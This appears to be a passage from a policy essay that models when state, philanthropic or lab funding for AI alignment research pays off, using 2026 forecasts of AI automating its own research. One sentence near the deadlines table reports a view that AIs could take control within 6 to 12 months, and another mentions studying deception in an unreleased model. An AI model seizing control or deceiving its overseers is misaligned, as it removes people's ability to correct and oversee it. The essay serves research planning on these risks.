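A tenfold increase in the budget brings the break-even forward by only ten weeks, while halving the delay brings it forward by more than a year. Poor choices make surprisingly little difference when the budget is very large. Even if the state wasted 80 percent of its money, it would catch up just three months later than in the first row. But at $200 million a year, the state's useful spending only equals the philanthropy's, so it never makes up for the late start. The UK AI Security Institute's planned £60 million a year (about $81 million) is well below that.

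Delay matters less when the deadline is much later than the break-even. Over ten years, the state would usefully spend $6.4 billion and the philanthropy $790 million. Another year of delay would reduce the state's useful spending by $800 million, but halving the share it spends well would reduce it by $3.2 billion.

### With 50 experts, the state never catches up

Suppose that the field has 50 experts and that each can direct $1.7 million of compute a year, which is what Anthropic's April project would have used in a year if its nine agents had run continuously. The field can then use $85 million a year. The philanthropy usefully spends $68 million and the state $34 million, so the state starts later and falls further behind every year. More than $1.9 billion of the state's annual budget is idle, so another $10 billion would make no difference.

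Even if the state never funded a bad project, it would still need 9.5 years to overtake the philanthropy. Increasing the amount that the field can use would help more. Once the field can use more than $200 million a year, the state's useful spending is higher than the philanthropy's. Reaching that level takes about 118 experts if k is $1.7 million, or a k of more than $4 million if there are 50 experts. The state would overtake the philanthropy after 3.9 years if the field could use $400 million a year, and after 2.5 years if it could use $1 billion.

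The model may understate how well the state would do, because it treats experts and compute as strict complements. If their elasticity of substitution were 1, the state's tenfold lead in useful spending would give it about 3.2 times as much research a year, and it would overtake after 2.9 years, no matter how few experts there were.

### Adding a lab with no delay

A frontier lab already has the machines and the models, so its delay is zero. Assume that it spends $18 billion a year on compute, about Anthropic's rate in early 2026, and that 60 percent of what it calls safety spending is useful. Its staff are probably good judges of research, but some of the work mainly improves products. (The 60 percent is another guess.)

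If there are plenty of experts, a lab that gives 1 percent of its compute to safety adds $108 million of useful spending a year, and the state overtakes it after 2.3 years. At 4 percent, close to the rough estimate for Anthropic, the state needs 4.3 years. At 5 percent, the share that Gan assumes for a lab at full speed, it needs 6.2 years. At about 7.4 percent or more, the state never catches up.

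These figures hold the lab's spending constant, which is unrealistic. Anthropic's spending on compute almost quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. If the lab's spending merely doubled each year and the state's budget stayed the same, the state would never overtake the lab, even if the lab spent only 1 percent of its compute budget on safety.

Where experts are scarce, the share hardly matters. Fifty experts with a k of $1.7 million could use less than half a percent of the lab's compute. But that value comes from work on small models, and k is probably much higher for people who experiment on frontier models, as the compute shortages at OpenAI's Superalignment team suggest.

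A state with authority over the lab might do better to regulate it than to compete with it. A rule raising the safety share from 1 to 5 percent would add $432 million of useful spending a year as soon as it took effect, if the lab used the extra compute as effectively as the rest. Passing the rule would also take time, and any product work the lab relabelled as safety research would reduce the gain.

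### Which funder each shortage favours

A chip shortage either reduces what the budget B can buy or lengthens the delay d. The longer delay is usually worse. If chip prices doubled, the state's $2 billion would buy what $1 billion buys now, and the state would overtake the philanthropy after 2.5 years. If the state instead paid the old price but waited another year for the chips, it would overtake the philanthropy after 3.3 years.

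So a state might sensibly pay a very high price for early delivery. Suppose it can get chips in one year at double the price or in two years at the normal price. The expensive option gives more useful research for any deadline less than three years away.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that governments build subsidised computing clusters exclusively for foundational research. The proposal concerns science in general, but similar clusters for alignment research would stop start-ups and labs from outbidding safety researchers. A government would have to build them before the shortage.

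When labs restrict their best models, outside funders need access to those models more than they need a larger budget. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the models behind the company's recent acceleration are unreleased. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable one said it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. Self-reports like these are often too high, but the difference suggests that one expert could direct much more work inside the lab than outside it. However large its budget, an outside funder can't usefully spend money on research into the unreleased model itself unless the lab or a law gives its researchers access.

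| Situation | Favoured funder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experts scarce | Philanthropies, and labs that already employ the experts | Money beyond k × N is idle, so speed and judgment matter more |
| Money scarce | States, if the deadline is more than about two years away; labs or philanthropies before that | A large budget outweighs waste but cannot buy anything before it arrives |
| Chips scarce | Labs at first, then states that reserved or built capacity early | Owners of chips keep working, while late buyers pay more or wait |
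| Best models restricted | Labs, or states with legal authority or an access agreement | No budget can buy what the owner refuses to sell |

More than one row can apply at once. A team that studies deception in an unreleased model may lack both experts and access to it, and a billion-dollar grant would not quickly solve either problem.

### Deadlines in 2027 and after 2030

The right value of T depends on when AI agents take over AI research, because alignment researchers want results before companies rely on those agents to build the next ones. Several forecasters revised their dates in November 2026, after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and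 attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their earliest median, February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of their forecasting model that match METR's finding. Extrapolating from what employees say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.

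Other forecasters are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger thezvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and says it would be surprising but not shocking if none existed at the end of 2028. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

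Cunningham and colleagues were more cautious in September, before METR's report. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or compute if each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9 percent, though it seemed to be rising. They don't give a date, but progress that depends on hiring and new chips could slow when either runs short.

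The November forecasts rely heavily on one company and on evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

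The next table applies the model to four deadlines, assuming that all funders decide at the start of 2027 and that experts are plentiful. The lab gives 4 percent of its compute to safety. The last column is for a state that rents chips and starts spending after six months.

| Deadline | Philanthropy | Lab | State, two-year delay | State that rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | $70 million | $430 million | 0 | $400 million |
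| Mid-2028 | $110 million | $650 million | 0 | $800 million |
| Mid-2030 | $270 million | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| End of 2036 | $790 million | $4.3 billion | $6.4 billion | $7.6 billion |

If the short forecasts are right, a state that waits for its own supercomputer contributes nothing in time. A state that rents could still contribute more than the philanthropy if there are enough experts. With only 50 experts and a k of $1.7 million, the renting state would usefully spend $17 million by the end of 2027, compared with the philanthropy's $60 million. Under some forecasts, even six months may be too slow. According to thezvi, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take control within 6 to 12 months.

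Forecasts also change faster than governments can build. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. In November, Eli Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. That revision of about three years is longer than the state's entire delay in the model. A minister who approved a two-year purchase in August could have expected the machine to be useful for a year or more, but by November might have expected it to arrive too late.

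The next revision to the forecasts could be in the opposite direction. thezvi argues that a plan is poor if it needs more time than the shortest plausible forecast allows, or if it fails when events take longer than expected. This gives a state a reason to rent some compute now and also order its own machines. It would pay more per GPU-hour at first, and might end up with a supercomputer it no longer needs.

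### When experts stop being the limit

Short forecasts pose another problem for states, because the agents that would make large budgets useful may arrive just before the deadline. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) roughly estimates that effective research labour has increased tenfold, starting from METR's finding that the pace of progress has roughly doubled. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms. If experiment compute matters equally, the increase in effective labour is the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is slightly higher because further ideas are also getting harder to find.

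If alignment experts could likewise direct ten times as much compute, k would rise from $1.7 million to $17 million. Fifty experts could then use $850 million a year, and the state would overtake the philanthropy after 2.6 years instead of never. But Cotra's estimate is for capability research, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that alignment may improve more slowly because capability researchers get feedback more easily. So the deadline could arrive before k has risen much.

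Suppose agents suddenly end the shortage of experts and one year is left to do the work. A state with its budget, machines and staff ready could usefully spend $800 million in that year, ten times as much as the philanthropy. If it waited for proof that agents could do the research and only then began a purchase that takes two years, it would contribute nothing, whether that year was 2027 or 2035. A later date would help the state only if it used the extra time to prepare.

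A slowdown would help too. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If a pause moved the deadline from mid-2028 to mid-2029, the state with a two-year delay would have $400 million of useful spending instead of none, while the philanthropy would have $190 million instead of $110 million. A larger budget could not have helped the state meet the earlier deadline, because it would not yet have started spending.

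### Early research, partners and displaced donors

In the model, a dollar of useful research has the same value whenever a funder spends it, but in Gan's scenario early safety research is worth more. If useful work lost half its value with each year of delay, and the supply of experts did not limit spending, the state would overtake the philanthropy after 2.5 years instead of 2.2. If the work lost half its value every six months, the state would never catch up.

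Some arguments also favor spending later. Gan contrasts these results with economic growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies put more resources into safety as they grow richer. The results differ partly because the danger in Gan's scenario ends with the takeoff period. Better agents might also get more research out of a dollar in 2029 than in 2027. That would help a state that starts late, but it would also help everyone else still spending.

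The simplest way for funders to cooperate is to take turns. A philanthropy could support the field for the two years before the state's money arrives, and spend some of its own money on training experts. If this raised the number of experts from 50 to 150, with k still at $1.7 million, the state's useful spending would triple from $34 million to $102 million a year. The state could also delegate its spending to people who choose faster and better. If this halved its delay to one year and raised the share it spends well from 40 to 60 percent, it would overtake the philanthropy in less than 13 months in a field with plenty of experts.

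But donors might also stop giving as soon as a government announces its programme. The field would then have no outside money for two years and would lose about $150 million of useful research. If there were plenty of experts, the state would make up that loss within about eleven weeks of starting to spend. If the deadline fell before then, the announcement would have done more harm than good.

When experts are scarce, the state can do harm even if every donor stays. Suppose it offers higher salaries and hires away 25 of the 50 experts. The philanthropy's half of the field then produces $34 million of useful research a year and the state's half produces $17 million, for a total of $51 million, down from $68 million before the state arrived. The state would have done more good by leaving the experts where they were and paying to train others.
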